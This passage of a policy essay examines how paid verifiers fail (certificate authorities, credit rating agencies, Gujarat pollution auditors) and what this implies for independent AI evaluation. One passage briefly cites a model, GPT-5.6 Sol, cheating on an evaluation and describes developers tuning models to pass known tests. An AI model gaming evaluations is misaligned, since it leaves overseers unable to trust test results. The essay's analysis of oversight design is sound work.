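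Mozilla stopped accepting audits from that office, an unusual step. Mozilla's *CA/Auditor Compliance* names no other refused auditor, so Mozilla apparently did not ban PricewaterhouseCoopers over DigiNotar. Mozilla acknowledges on the page that auditors "are not themselves audited in a public way". It therefore keeps public files on auditors' mistakes and looks for patterns, but it doesn't require auditors to respond. By 2020, it was also checking auditors' qualifications (Mozilla, 2020).

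Mozilla's penalty had a weakness because the cut-off depended on the date in the certificate, which WoSign wrote, and WoSign had just been lying about dates. Mozilla threatened to remove both companies immediately and permanently if it found more backdating. In later cases Chrome instead used the earliest date on which a log promised to record the certificate, which an authority can't choose.

### Symantec's delegated checks

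In 2015 Symantec, one of the largest authorities, admitted issuing 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the sites' owners, including Google. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reported that Google found several more in the public logs with "a few minutes of work". Symantec then searched again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for sites that nobody had registered. Google was alarmed that Symantec had missed the scale of the problem even after an audit, and required it to log all its new certificates from June 2016.

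In January 2017 a post on a Mozilla forum drew attention to more questionable certificates. Four outside companies had been checking applicants and issuing certificates in Symantec's name. The number of certificates in question grew from 127 to at least 30,000 as Google asked more questions. The Hacker News (2017) reported that Symantec called the larger figure exaggerated. Mozilla explained that it covers more than 10,000 certificates from one partner, CrossCert, and more than 20,000 from the other three. It is a count of certificates the partners issued, not of forgeries. Nobody could be confident that the partners had checked the applicants properly, and some of the records needed to find out were unreliable.

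Auditors examined Symantec's partners, Symantec read those audits, the accounting firm KPMG audited Symantec, and the browser makers read KPMG's reports. But one partner, CrossCert, had cut the scope of its audit to save money, and Mozilla reported that Symantec hadn't noticed. Another partner's audit showed that untrusted staff could issue certificates. Symantec admitted that both it and KPMG had missed the absence of some required audits. KPMG had concentrated on whether Symantec had received the partners' reports, what opinions they contained, and what Symantec planned to do about any problems. Symantec ended the partner programme and concluded that outside auditors' claims needed "far greater oversight" than it had expected (Symantec, 2017).

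Even the browser makers sometimes ignored a warning. Symantec's audits for 2015 listed faults, such as unauthorised employees who could issue certificates. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* admits that Mozilla did not object when it received the audits, and says it would therefore be unreasonable to punish Symantec for those faults alone.

Symantec was in turn lenient with UniCredit, a bank it had given the power to issue certificates. UniCredit repeatedly broke the technical rules and lacked the required audits. Symantec worked with the bank "over a long period of time", told it to stop, and withdrew the power only after UniCredit issued one more certificate in October 2016. Symantec said it had wanted to minimise disruption to a customer.

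The browser makers had a similar problem with Symantec, which accounted for more than 30% of all valid certificates in January 2015. Google argued that distrusting them all at once would break many sites and train users to ignore security warnings. If only one browser did this, people would blame that browser. Some site owners objected that even a gradual removal punished innocent customers for Symantec's mistakes. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out the final timetable. Chrome stopped trusting the older certificates in spring 2018 and the rest that October, with a small exception for independently run authorities. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert.

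The table shows how much longer a removal took when more sites depended on the authority.

| Authority | Public alarm | New certificates refused | Old certificates refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar (most browsers) | 28 August 2011 | By about 3 September 2011 | By about 3 September 2011 |
| WoSign and StartCom (Firefox) | August 2016 | After 21 October 2016 | January 2018 |
| Symantec (Chrome) | January 2017 | After 1 December 2017 | April to October 2018 |
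| Entrust (Chrome) | May 2024 | After 11 November 2024 | Left to expire |

DigiNotar was also the only one of these with a known attack in progress, which partly explains the speed of its removal. Still, an authority with a third of the market could reasonably expect browser makers to be more patient with it than with a small one. The threat of removal is more believable when removal can be gradual, because a browser maker can then carry it out without breaking a large part of the web.

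Entrust, another long-established American authority, issued thousands of certificates that broke technical rules and was slow to revoke them. Google announced in June 2024 that Chrome would refuse Entrust's new certificates, and Mozilla followed. In May 2025 Google announced the same penalty for Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, citing repeated failures to follow the rules and broken promises to improve. Google judged that authorities that handled small failures badly might also handle a dangerous one badly, and it didn't rely on a forged certificate in any of these cases.

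### Twelve certificates that nobody noticed

In September 2025 a post on a public mailing list reported that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service that translates site names into internet addresses. Cloudflare, the American company that runs the service, searched the logs and found twelve such certificates, the first from February 2024. Someone who held the certificates' secret keys and could redirect users' traffic could have posed as the service and seen which sites those users were looking up. Fina said it had made the certificates by mistake during internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse.

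The logs had worked, and the certificates had been public for up to nineteen months, but nobody had raised the alarm. Cloudflare was unusually well placed to do so, because it runs its own logs and offers customers a service that warns them of new certificates. It admitted that its monitoring had failed to alert it to certificates for IP addresses, that it hadn't filtered its alerts well enough to handle their volume, and that it had therefore not turned them on for all its domains.

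If Cloudflare could miss this, a small charity could easily miss a forgery of its own site. The charity has to rely on a service that reads the logs for it. It can at least test that service with little effort by ordering an unexpected certificate for its own site and seeing whether the service sends a warning, much as Ann took money from her own till to test Bob.

Differences between root lists limited the danger. Of the four main lists, only Microsoft's included Fina, so the certificates would have worked in Microsoft's Edge browser but not in Chrome, Firefox or Safari. Independent root lists protect users of some browsers from mistakes in another browser's list.

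### Who checks the browser makers?

The makers of browsers and operating systems can effectively put a certificate authority out of business, and no regulator oversees them in the way they oversee the authorities. They also have their own interests. Google announced in January 2017 that it would run its own root authority, the same month the Symantec inquiry began, so it may have had a motive to treat a competitor harshly. However, the evidence against Symantec was strong, and Mozilla, which had no such business, agreed to a similar timetable.

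Public evidence helps restrain the browser makers, since anyone could inspect the impossible dates on WoSign's certificates or argue with Google's plan for Symantec. This restraint is weaker when a company decides in private, and in 2017 Google noted that neither Microsoft nor Apple announced such changes in advance. Competition also restrains browser makers, but mainly from being too strict, because a browser that refuses too many sites will lose users. Few people would switch browsers because theirs had been too lenient with an obscure authority.

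The European Union has tried to add a legal restraint on browsers. Article 45 of its eIDAS regulation on electronic identity, revised in 2024, requires them to recognise "qualified" website certificates. Authorities supervised by EU governments issue these certificates, which name the legal entity behind a site. An ordinary certificate may prove only that someone controls the site's domain name.

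Supporters argue that private companies, most of them American, shouldn't have the last word on which European authorities people can rely on. They also want users to see who runs a site, information that the main browsers made less prominent in 2019. The Dutch government had raised a related concern after DigiNotar. In a letter, the interior minister pointed out that no law covered ordinary web certificates, so the Dutch regulator had no powers over them, and called for a European legal basis.

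Opponents, including Mozilla and several hundred security researchers who signed an open letter in 2023, feared that browsers would have to accept any authority a government chose and could not impose their own stricter security rules. A government could then use a compliant authority to intercept traffic, as the attackers in Iran had done with forged DigiNotar certificates. Because any authority can normally vouch for any site, one country's bad choice could put users everywhere at risk.

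The introduction to the final text includes a concession that browser makers remain free to protect web traffic with the technology they think best. Supporters take this to mean that a browser can display the identity in a qualified certificate without relying on the certificate for encryption. The binding articles are stricter, because a browser maker that takes precautions against particular certificates must have well-founded security concerns and report them. If the national supervisor investigates and leaves the certificate's qualified status in place, it asks the browser maker to end the precautions.

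The DigiNotar case gives both sides some support. The company was a registered supplier of qualified certificates for electronic signatures and had passed an audit against the European standard for them, so official recognition did not guarantee security. SCL's *The DigiNotar Case*, a commentary on an earlier version of the EU's plans, doubted that extending the same framework to web certificates would fix the failures. The regulator ended DigiNotar's registration on 14 September 2011, eleven days after most browser makers had withdrawn their trust. Professional bodies for notaries and bailiffs then went to court, unsuccessfully, to keep their certificates valid until they had replacements.

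But OPTA also held a hearing, answered the trustee's objections point by point and published its reasons. An authority that a browser maker removes has no right to any of these. A good compromise would let browser makers remove an authority at once but give the authority a right to an independent review afterwards, since a mistaken removal loses the authority business while a delayed one may expose thousands of people's email. The eIDAS rules come close to this for individual certificates, but they leave the final judgement to the supervisor in the authority's own country, which may have approved the authority itself.

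### What carries over to AI

If someone issues a certificate for google.com that Google never ordered, Google can tell from its own records that it is a forgery. The domain owner is best able to recognise a forged certificate and is also harmed by it, so it has a reason to look. AI evaluation rarely works this way. A hospital can't tell from a published report that an evaluator misjudged a model's biological risks. The developer may be able to tell, but it is the party being assessed. If three evaluators disagree about a model, a public log of their reports will record the disagreement without showing who is right.

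A log could still settle questions of fact about AI evaluations. If an evaluator logged a fingerprint of its report before the company reviewed it, nobody could later pass off a softened version as the original. A fingerprint of the test results, logged before a model's release, would prove that the results existed by then, much as the log's promise proved that WoSign's certificates did not yet exist at a given time. A log can also record which version of an AI system a company released. Somebody would still have to read these logs, and Cloudflare's lapse suggests naming that person in advance.

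Enforcement would be harder to copy. When Chrome drops an authority, billions of devices start refusing its certificates without their owners doing anything. No equivalent software blocks an AI model when its evaluator loses credibility. Large buyers, cloud providers or governments could refuse such models, but a cloud provider that earns money from a model has a reason not to. Replacing a discredited evaluator might also be harder than replacing Symantec, whose customers could move to dozens of other authorities. Few organisations can evaluate the most capable AI models, so a buyer with no alternative might keep accepting a poor evaluator's reports.

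The way Google dealt with Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock may be easier to apply to AI. Outsiders can't always judge whether a model is safe, but they can check whether a developer reported an incident on time, fixed what it promised to fix and answered questions truthfully. The same checks apply to an evaluator that has made a mistake. An organisation that does all this could still misjudge a model's safety, but repeated bad conduct gives a buyer or regulator grounds to act before anyone has settled whether the model is safe.

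## What happened when issuers paid for their own credit ratings?

Credit rating agencies offer better evidence than certificate authorities about whether a verifier's behavior depends on who pays it. In the 1970s, the agencies stopped charging the investors who used their ratings and started charging the borrowers they rated. Most certificate authorities earn their money from the sites they check, so we can't tell from their record how they would have behaved if someone else had paid.

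A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Companies borrow by selling bonds, which promise the buyer interest and repayment. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the ratings business. Their ratings run from AAA (Aaa at Moody's), for the safest debts, down to D, for debts in default. Ratings of BBB− or higher are "investment grade", and the rest are "speculative grade", or junk.

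The agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging issuers (the borrowers who sell the bonds) in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) relay one explanation, that cheap photocopying let investors share ratings without paying. By 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the sum borrowed, or \$212,500 for a \$500 million bond, and investors could read the rating for free.

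Regulators also made ratings hard to do without. From the 1930s, US bank regulators used ratings to restrict which bonds banks could hold, and in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied brokers' capital requirements to ratings from agencies it recognised. Many pension funds and insurers can hold only investment-grade debt, or must set aside more capital for anything riskier. Frank Partnoy, an American law professor, argued that the agencies were therefore selling a "regulatory license". A pension fund limited to investment-grade bonds needs the rating even if its own analysts think it is wrong, so an agency can keep its customers without being accurate.

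It is hard to measure how much of the demand comes from such rules. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt point out in *The Value of Ratings* (2024) that a modern rating could move the market even if it contained no information, because some investors have to obey it. Their study therefore uses ratings from before the rules existed.

### How risky mortgages became AAA securities

The agencies' worst failure involved securities that banks built out of home loans:

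1. A bank put thousands of mortgages into a pool and sold investors the right to the repayments. The result was a residential mortgage-backed security.
2. The bank divided the pool into slices, called tranches. Repayments went to the top slice first, and losses fell on the bottom slice first. The top slice could get a AAA rating even if many of the loans were risky.
3. Banks also pooled lower slices from many such deals and divided the new pool in the same way. This was one kind of *collateralised debt obligation*, or CDO. Most CDO slices issued before mid-2007 were AAA.

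The third step works only if the slices in the pool don't all fail together. A CDO might, for example, hold 100 slices that each have a 10% chance of failing, and its AAA investors might lose money only if more than 20 fail. The chance that those investors lose money is less than one in 1,000 if the slices fail independently, but one in ten if they always fail together, as they might when house prices fall nationwide.

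Moody's gave its top rating to 9,029 mortgage-backed securities in 2006, more than 30 every working day. The figure comes from Phil Angelides, who chaired the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission and called the company "a Triple-A factory", according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Moody's Faulted for Chasing Market Share* (2010). The commission reported in 2011 that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. It wrote that large firms and investors had "blindly relied" on the rating agencies.

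A Senate subcommittee published its own investigation, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the same year. Moody's and S&P had each rated more than 10,000 residential mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007. Both began mass downgrades in July 2007, and on one day in January 2008 S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs. Investors who could hold only investment-grade debt then had to sell, which pushed prices down further. The senators blamed the agencies' pursuit of market share, pressure from investment banks, inaccurate models, too few staff, and the rules that made investors want high ratings.

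S&P paid \$1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims by the US Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia that it had misled investors. Moody's paid almost \$864 million in 2017 to settle similar claims. Neither admitted breaking the law. Moody's revenue had grown from \$457 million in 1997 to \$2.26 billion in 2007, so its settlement equaled less than five months of its 2007 revenue. A settlement that small, paid a decade later, is a weak deterrent for a manager who wants to win this year's business.

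### What changed when S&P started charging issuers

None of this proves that the payments caused the inflated ratings. A stronger test would compare the same agency's ratings of the same kind of bond under both systems, and the four-year gap between Moody's switch and S&P's comes close to allowing that. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging in July 1974, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

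Both agencies were rating the same bonds, so a change in the economy or in the quality of the bonds can't easily explain the rise in S&P's ratings. The ratings also rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to cut an issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and save it \$51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

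Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, however, since S&P could have been too strict before. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, compared with agencies paid by investors. One plausible reason is that an agency considers a company's confidential information only if the company pays for the rating. Payment may have both given S&P better information and made it a little more generous to its best customers. But a fifth of a category is much smaller than the gap between junk and AAA, so the switch to issuer payment can't explain the mortgage disaster by itself.

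### Did a third agency make ratings better?

Many politicians and regulators hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this by studying the growth of Fitch, which issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others, so they could check what happened to Moody's and S&P's ratings where the new competition was strongest.

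The older agencies' ratings rose in those industries and became less informative. In industries where Fitch had a small share (13%), speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade ones. Where Fitch had a large share (31%), they were only 2.2 times as likely. Ratings also matched bond prices less closely. The exact ratios are uncertain because the sample contained fewer than 200 defaults, but all three measures got worse.

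Becker and Milbourn think reputation explains why ratings predicted defaults less well where Fitch was strong. An agency stays honest partly to protect its future profits, and a new competitor reduces those profits. Becker and Milbourn also checked whether Fitch had simply done well in industries where defaults were hard to predict, but they found that defaults were no harder to predict from company accounts alone where Fitch was strong.

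Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, disagree. They also used Fitch's market share, but found no relation between it and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. They think something else about certain industries led to both higher ratings and more business for Fitch. Becker and Milbourn mention another study, of insurers' ratings, where S&P's arrival as a second agency made the ratings more informative. So the evidence doesn't establish that competition always harms ratings, but it gives little support to the hope that another agency paid by issuers would have prevented the crisis.

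### Better ratings than the model allowed

A rating agency's computer model estimated how much of a CDO was safe enough for a AAA rating, but analysts could depart from its estimate. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) measured how often analysts did so, using one major agency's data on 916 CDOs from 1997 to 2007. The data included both the model's output and the final rating.

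The researchers first built their own simple simulation. Its results were close to those of the agency's model (a correlation of 0.82), so the agency's model seems to have been fairly standard. The final ratings were much further from the agency's model (a correlation of 0.49). In 84% of cases, the agency gave an AAA rating to more of the CDO than its model supported. On average, the AAA part exceeded what the model supported by 12.1% of the whole CDO.

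The agency made the largest upward adjustments to the weakest deals. In the fifth of CDOs that did worst in the model, 42.6% of the deal qualified for a AAA rating under the model, and the agency raised this to 69.4%. The agency added almost nothing in the best fifth. Griffin and Tang looked for legitimate reasons, such as insurance or an experienced manager, but these didn't explain the pattern. The CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered more downgrades later, which would be surprising if the analysts had noticed strengths that the model missed.

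The agency was also lenient with its default standards. Before April 2007, more than nine in ten of the AAA slices met only the standard for AA, one grade lower. Griffin and Tang estimate that without either kind of leniency the AAA slices would have averaged BBB, and the 916 CDOs would have been worth about \$86 billion less. Their published 2012 version keeps the main finding, that a leading agency often went beyond its own model in the issuer's favour.

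This doesn't prove that anyone sold a rating. The SEC reviewed more than two million of the agencies' emails and found only a few embarrassing ones. In the best-known one, an analyst complained that the model missed half of a deal's risk, and joked that the agency would rate a deal even if cows had put it together.

### Shopping for the best opinion

Banks had a lot of influence over the ratings they received. They had free access to the agencies' software, so they could often predict a rating before asking for it. They could then adjust the deal until it just passed. If an agency still refused to give the rating a bank wanted, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and go to another agency.

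*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) showed that such shopping can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest and unbiased. In a simple example with invented numbers, a security deserves a score of 70. Each agency's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, always by the same amount, and the issuer publishes only the highest estimate. The table shows the average published score.

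| Agencies consulted | Simple security (estimates off by 2) | Complex security (estimates off by 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 71 | 80 |
| 3 | 71.5 | 85 |

Agencies nearly agree on a simple security, so an issuer gains little by asking several of them for ratings. The issuer gains a lot when the security is complex, and each extra agency it asks makes the published rating more misleading. Investors could correct for this if they knew how many agencies the issuer had asked, but they usually didn't.

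The theory would also explain why serious ratings inflation appeared only decades after issuers began paying for ratings in the 1970s. Skreta and Veldkamp attribute the delay to securities becoming much more complex. They found that having investors request the ratings would reduce the bias, but that the market for ratings could collapse because each investor would rather wait for someone else to pay. Photocopying had created the same problem.

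*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models rating agencies that can themselves be dishonest. An agency earns its fee only if the issuer accepts the rating, and some investors take ratings at face value. The agency compares the fee with the business it would lose if someone exposed an inflated rating. If the fee is \$600,000, the future business is worth \$10 million and the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected loss is \$1 million and the agency does better by rating honestly. In a boom, few borrowers default, so the chance of exposure might fall to 5%. The expected loss is then only \$500,000, and the agency does better by inflating the rating. A competitor that took half of the agency's future business would have the same effect, and Becker and Milbourn prefer this explanation for Fitch's impact.

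Bolton and colleagues also found that investors can be worse off with two agencies than with one, even if neither agency becomes less honest, because the issuer can shop for the better rating. They proposed requiring issuers to pay before learning the rating and requiring agencies to disclose every rating they produce. An agency could then be strict without losing money on the current deal, and the issuer couldn't hide a bad rating.

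Griffin and Tang returned to the CDO data with Jordan Nickerson to test whether banks had picked the most lenient agency or the agencies had lowered their standards to match each other. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?* they report that an agency tended to rate above its model's result when its competitor used more lenient assumptions. AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. Investors had paid more for slices with both ratings, presumably because they thought the two agencies had independently reached the same view.

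### What can be said for the agencies

Concern for their reputations seems to have kept rating agencies fairly honest about ordinary corporate bonds. Becker and Milbourn cite a study by Covitz and Harrison of Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002, which found that this concern outweighed the conflict of interest. Issuers paid the same agencies to rate both corporate bonds and mortgage securities, so something besides the payment must explain why the mortgage ratings failed so much worse.

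Companies can't shop for bond ratings in the United States as easily as banks could for ratings of mortgage securities. Moody's and S&P rate almost every public corporate bond whether or not the issuer pays, because they can work from published accounts. A bank with a mortgage security could prevent an unwanted rating by withholding the information needed to rate it. People could also check corporate bond ratings against a long record of defaults, whereas many mortgage securities were new.

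*Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), from the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, goes further in defending issuer payment, arguing that it produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. But this shows only that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order. A pension fund whose rules required very safe securities needed the AAA ones it bought to be very safe, not merely safer than the BBB ones.

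A stronger defence of the agencies is that investors don't always want accuracy either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. An investor who must hold highly rated bonds but wants more interest will welcome a generous rating on a risky one. In October 2007 Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, told his board that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends" (quoted in Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*). He added that issuers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades. Changing who pays would not remove the conflict created by rules that require some investors to hold highly rated bonds.

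Honest error also played a part. Nicolas Weill, who ran Moody's monitoring of mortgage securities in 2007, told the inquiry that early that year the company had believed the securities were adequately protected (Weill (2010), in *Testimony of Nicolas Weill*). The agencies' models underestimated how many mortgages would fail at once, and many banks and investors made the same mistake with their own money. The commission blamed both financial firms and agencies for letting models replace judgement, though it rejected the claim that nobody could have foreseen the crisis. Public supervisors also kept rating troubled banks as sound until shortly before the banks collapsed. The government had let financial firms choose their preferred regulators, which the commission called "a race to the weakest supervisor", so firms can shop for a verifier even when the verifier is a public body.

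The rating agencies were most optimistic about whichever type of debt earned them the most, according to a comparison summarized by the journal Review of Finance. In 2005 they made 2.5 times as much from structured products, such as mortgage securities, as from corporate bonds. A faulty model can't explain why an agency rated CDOs higher than the model's results justified. The models were probably too optimistic to begin with, and commercial pressure then pushed the ratings even higher.

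### Which of these conditions hold for AI evaluation?

AI evaluation resembles the market for mortgage securities. The clients are few and large, so an evaluator that upsets one could lose a big part of its work. The products are complex, and results can depend heavily on an evaluator's judgement, such as whether to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as failure. A developer that wanted its model to look less dangerous would prefer an evaluator that did. Developers can also run many published tests in advance, much as banks ran the agencies' software, and adjust the model until it passes.

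Evaluators can test a public model without the developer's permission, as Moody's can rate a company from its accounts. To test an internal model they need the developer's cooperation, much as an agency rating a mortgage security needs information from the bank. Concern for reputation may also do less to keep evaluators accurate than it does for agencies rating corporate bonds, because catastrophes that expose a bad evaluation would be rare, and hopefully there will never be enough of them to compare evaluators' records.

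Other conditions are absent so far. METR needs AI companies' permission for much of its work but takes no fees from them, while Anthropic does pay Accenture. Evaluators produce a few long reports a year instead of thousands of ratings. Above all, they don't yet award a short grade like AAA that a regulator could write into a rule and a buyer could accept without reading further. Such a grade would make evaluations easier to use, but it would also let developers shop among evaluators for the highest one.

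The White House accord of December 2026, under which six companies agreed to hire external auditors, creates demand for audits. If customers and officials only check that a company has an auditor, a lenient one will satisfy them as well as a strict one, and will probably be easier for the company to work with. Bolton and colleagues proposed disclosing every credit rating, and AI developers could easily take a similar precaution. Each could publish the name of every evaluator it approached about a model, including any that it dropped or that declined the terms, along with all their results. Readers would then know whether a report was the only one or the most favorable of several.

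## Does it help to change who chooses and pays the auditor?

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that is probably the best direct test of this question. Researchers and the pollution regulator decided by lot which factories would keep choosing and paying their own auditors, whereas economists who study rating agencies have to work with whatever changes the industry happened to go through.

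In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification. Even so, plants, auditors and the regulator all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about \$480 on average for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant cost around \$800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

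### The experiment in Gujarat

The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, 240 plants kept the old system and 233 had a new one:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor, so no money came from the plant.
3. The fee was fixed at about \$900, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
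4. Engineering colleges made unannounced *back-checks*, in which they repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges never audited plants of this class themselves.
5. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned about \$1,050 per audit, the next quarter \$800 and the least accurate quarter \$700.

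Towards the end, the colleges also checked some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that they might. The table shows the results for particulates (fine dust and soot), where "just under" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system, over the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old system, just under the limit | 73% | 19% |
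| New system, just under the limit | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, when the true share was about 59%. Some very clean plants also got readings just under the limit, perhaps because inventing an acceptable figure was cheaper than taking a measurement. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters that day, which might explain part of the gap, but it wouldn't easily explain why so many readings fell just under the limit.

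Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings were reported as legal by auditors under the old system but found to be over the limit in back-checks. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or 80%. About three in ten plants filed no report in a typical year, and adjusting for this reduced the fall to 19 points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants where they had the new terms, so the improvement didn't come just from better firms joining the scheme.

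Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the fall at 28%. The size of the fall is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

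Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain why honest audits mainly affected the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant was over ten times the limit.

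### Which of the changes mattered?

The researchers tested the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test them separately, so we can't tell whether random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee or the back-checks accounted for most of the improvement. Two findings offer some clues, though both are weaker evidence than the main comparison. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. And auditors who had recently been back-checked at a plant under the old system became more accurate at such plants, presumably because they realised they could be checked there too.

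Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no back-checks can keep the extra money or pass some of it to the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency will win business even with back-checks. An auditor assigned at random but paid \$480 can't afford to take the measurements. The argument seems right to me as economics, but the experiment didn't test it.

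### What Gujarat kept and what it left out

The pollution board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but it needed the High Court's consent, which came only in 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that the new guidelines also required someone to double-check the auditors' work. Four years later, on-site back-checks still hadn't started, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from an organisation that helped fund the experiment. Officials read the audit reports instead. A former official said the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie suspects that the obstacle was a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors.

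Gujarat therefore uses a version of the model that the experiment didn't test, and this version lacks the part that catches auditors who make up numbers. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the model but changed nothing.

In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules that require random assignment of auditors. The rules also mention audits that a project's owner assigns, and leave fees to later guidelines. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report is final. Two law students object in Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* that this replaces one opaque decision-maker with another and doesn't help when the government owns the polluting company. The rules also don't require anyone to publish the audits.

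### Factory auditors and familiar faces

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to look for child labour, unpaid overtime and blocked fire exits at the factories that supply them. Sometimes the brand pays, and sometimes the factory does. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid. They also reported fewer when a member of the team had audited the factory before, and when the team had less training or experience.

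Nobody assigned the payers at random or repeated the audits to find the true number of violations. Factories that pay for their own audits may be better run, and a factory may have fixed the problems an auditor found on an earlier visit. Still, the result on payment is consistent with the one from Gujarat, and the other results suggest that changing who pays wouldn't be enough. An auditor paid a fixed fee from a central pool can still grow fond of a factory manager or fail to recognise a forged time sheet.

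### Why the United States did not assign credit raters

In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken to stop banks from choosing who gave the first rating to their mortgage securities and similar products. A new board made up mostly of investors would have picked the rating agency instead. The bank would still have paid for that rating, and could have bought more afterwards.

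House and Senate negotiators dropped the amendment. Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act instead required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea and let it decide whether a system of assignment was necessary. The SEC's staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which took place the following May. The SEC's main package of rating reforms, adopted in August 2014, did not include assignment.

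Supporters argued that an agency that can't lose the next deal has no reason to please the bank, and that small agencies would get enough work to build a record. Opponents replied that an agency with guaranteed work has less reason to improve, and that a lottery might give a complicated deal to an agency that didn't understand it. They also feared that investors would treat an assigned rating as the government's own opinion, which would have fit poorly with the same Act's instruction to regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules.

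A board could meet the first objection by giving more work to accurate agencies, much as Gujarat paid accurate auditors more. But a back-check in Gujarat typically came ten days after the audit, while an inaccurate rating on a thirty-year mortgage security may take years to show. Until then, the board would have to judge agencies by their methods, and agencies that used the same mistaken model would all look sound.

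### Could a pool or a lottery work for AI?

Brundage and colleagues list other ways to pay AI auditors, including an industry levy, a regulator-run fund, and payment by insurers or large customers. They don't recommend any of them yet because there is little evidence beyond Gujarat. AI also differs from Gujarat's textile industry in ways that affect each proposal. Few people can audit AI systems, the evidence auditors need is secret, and there are only a handful of leading developers.

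A levy paid into a pooled fund is the easiest part to copy, since collecting it reveals no technical secrets, but it has to be compulsory. No single plant in Gujarat could have threatened the pool by withdrawing, but a large AI developer could. Suppose a fund needs \$300 million a year and one developer, with 40% of the industry's revenue, contributes \$120 million. If that developer can leave whenever it likes, every evaluator paid from the fund has a reason to keep it happy.

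Money also won't produce experts quickly. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised safety evaluators employed only a few hundred people full-time. A larger fund might at first only raise those people's salaries, although over several years it could train more experts. If developers sit on the fund's board, they can pick lenient evaluators together instead of separately.

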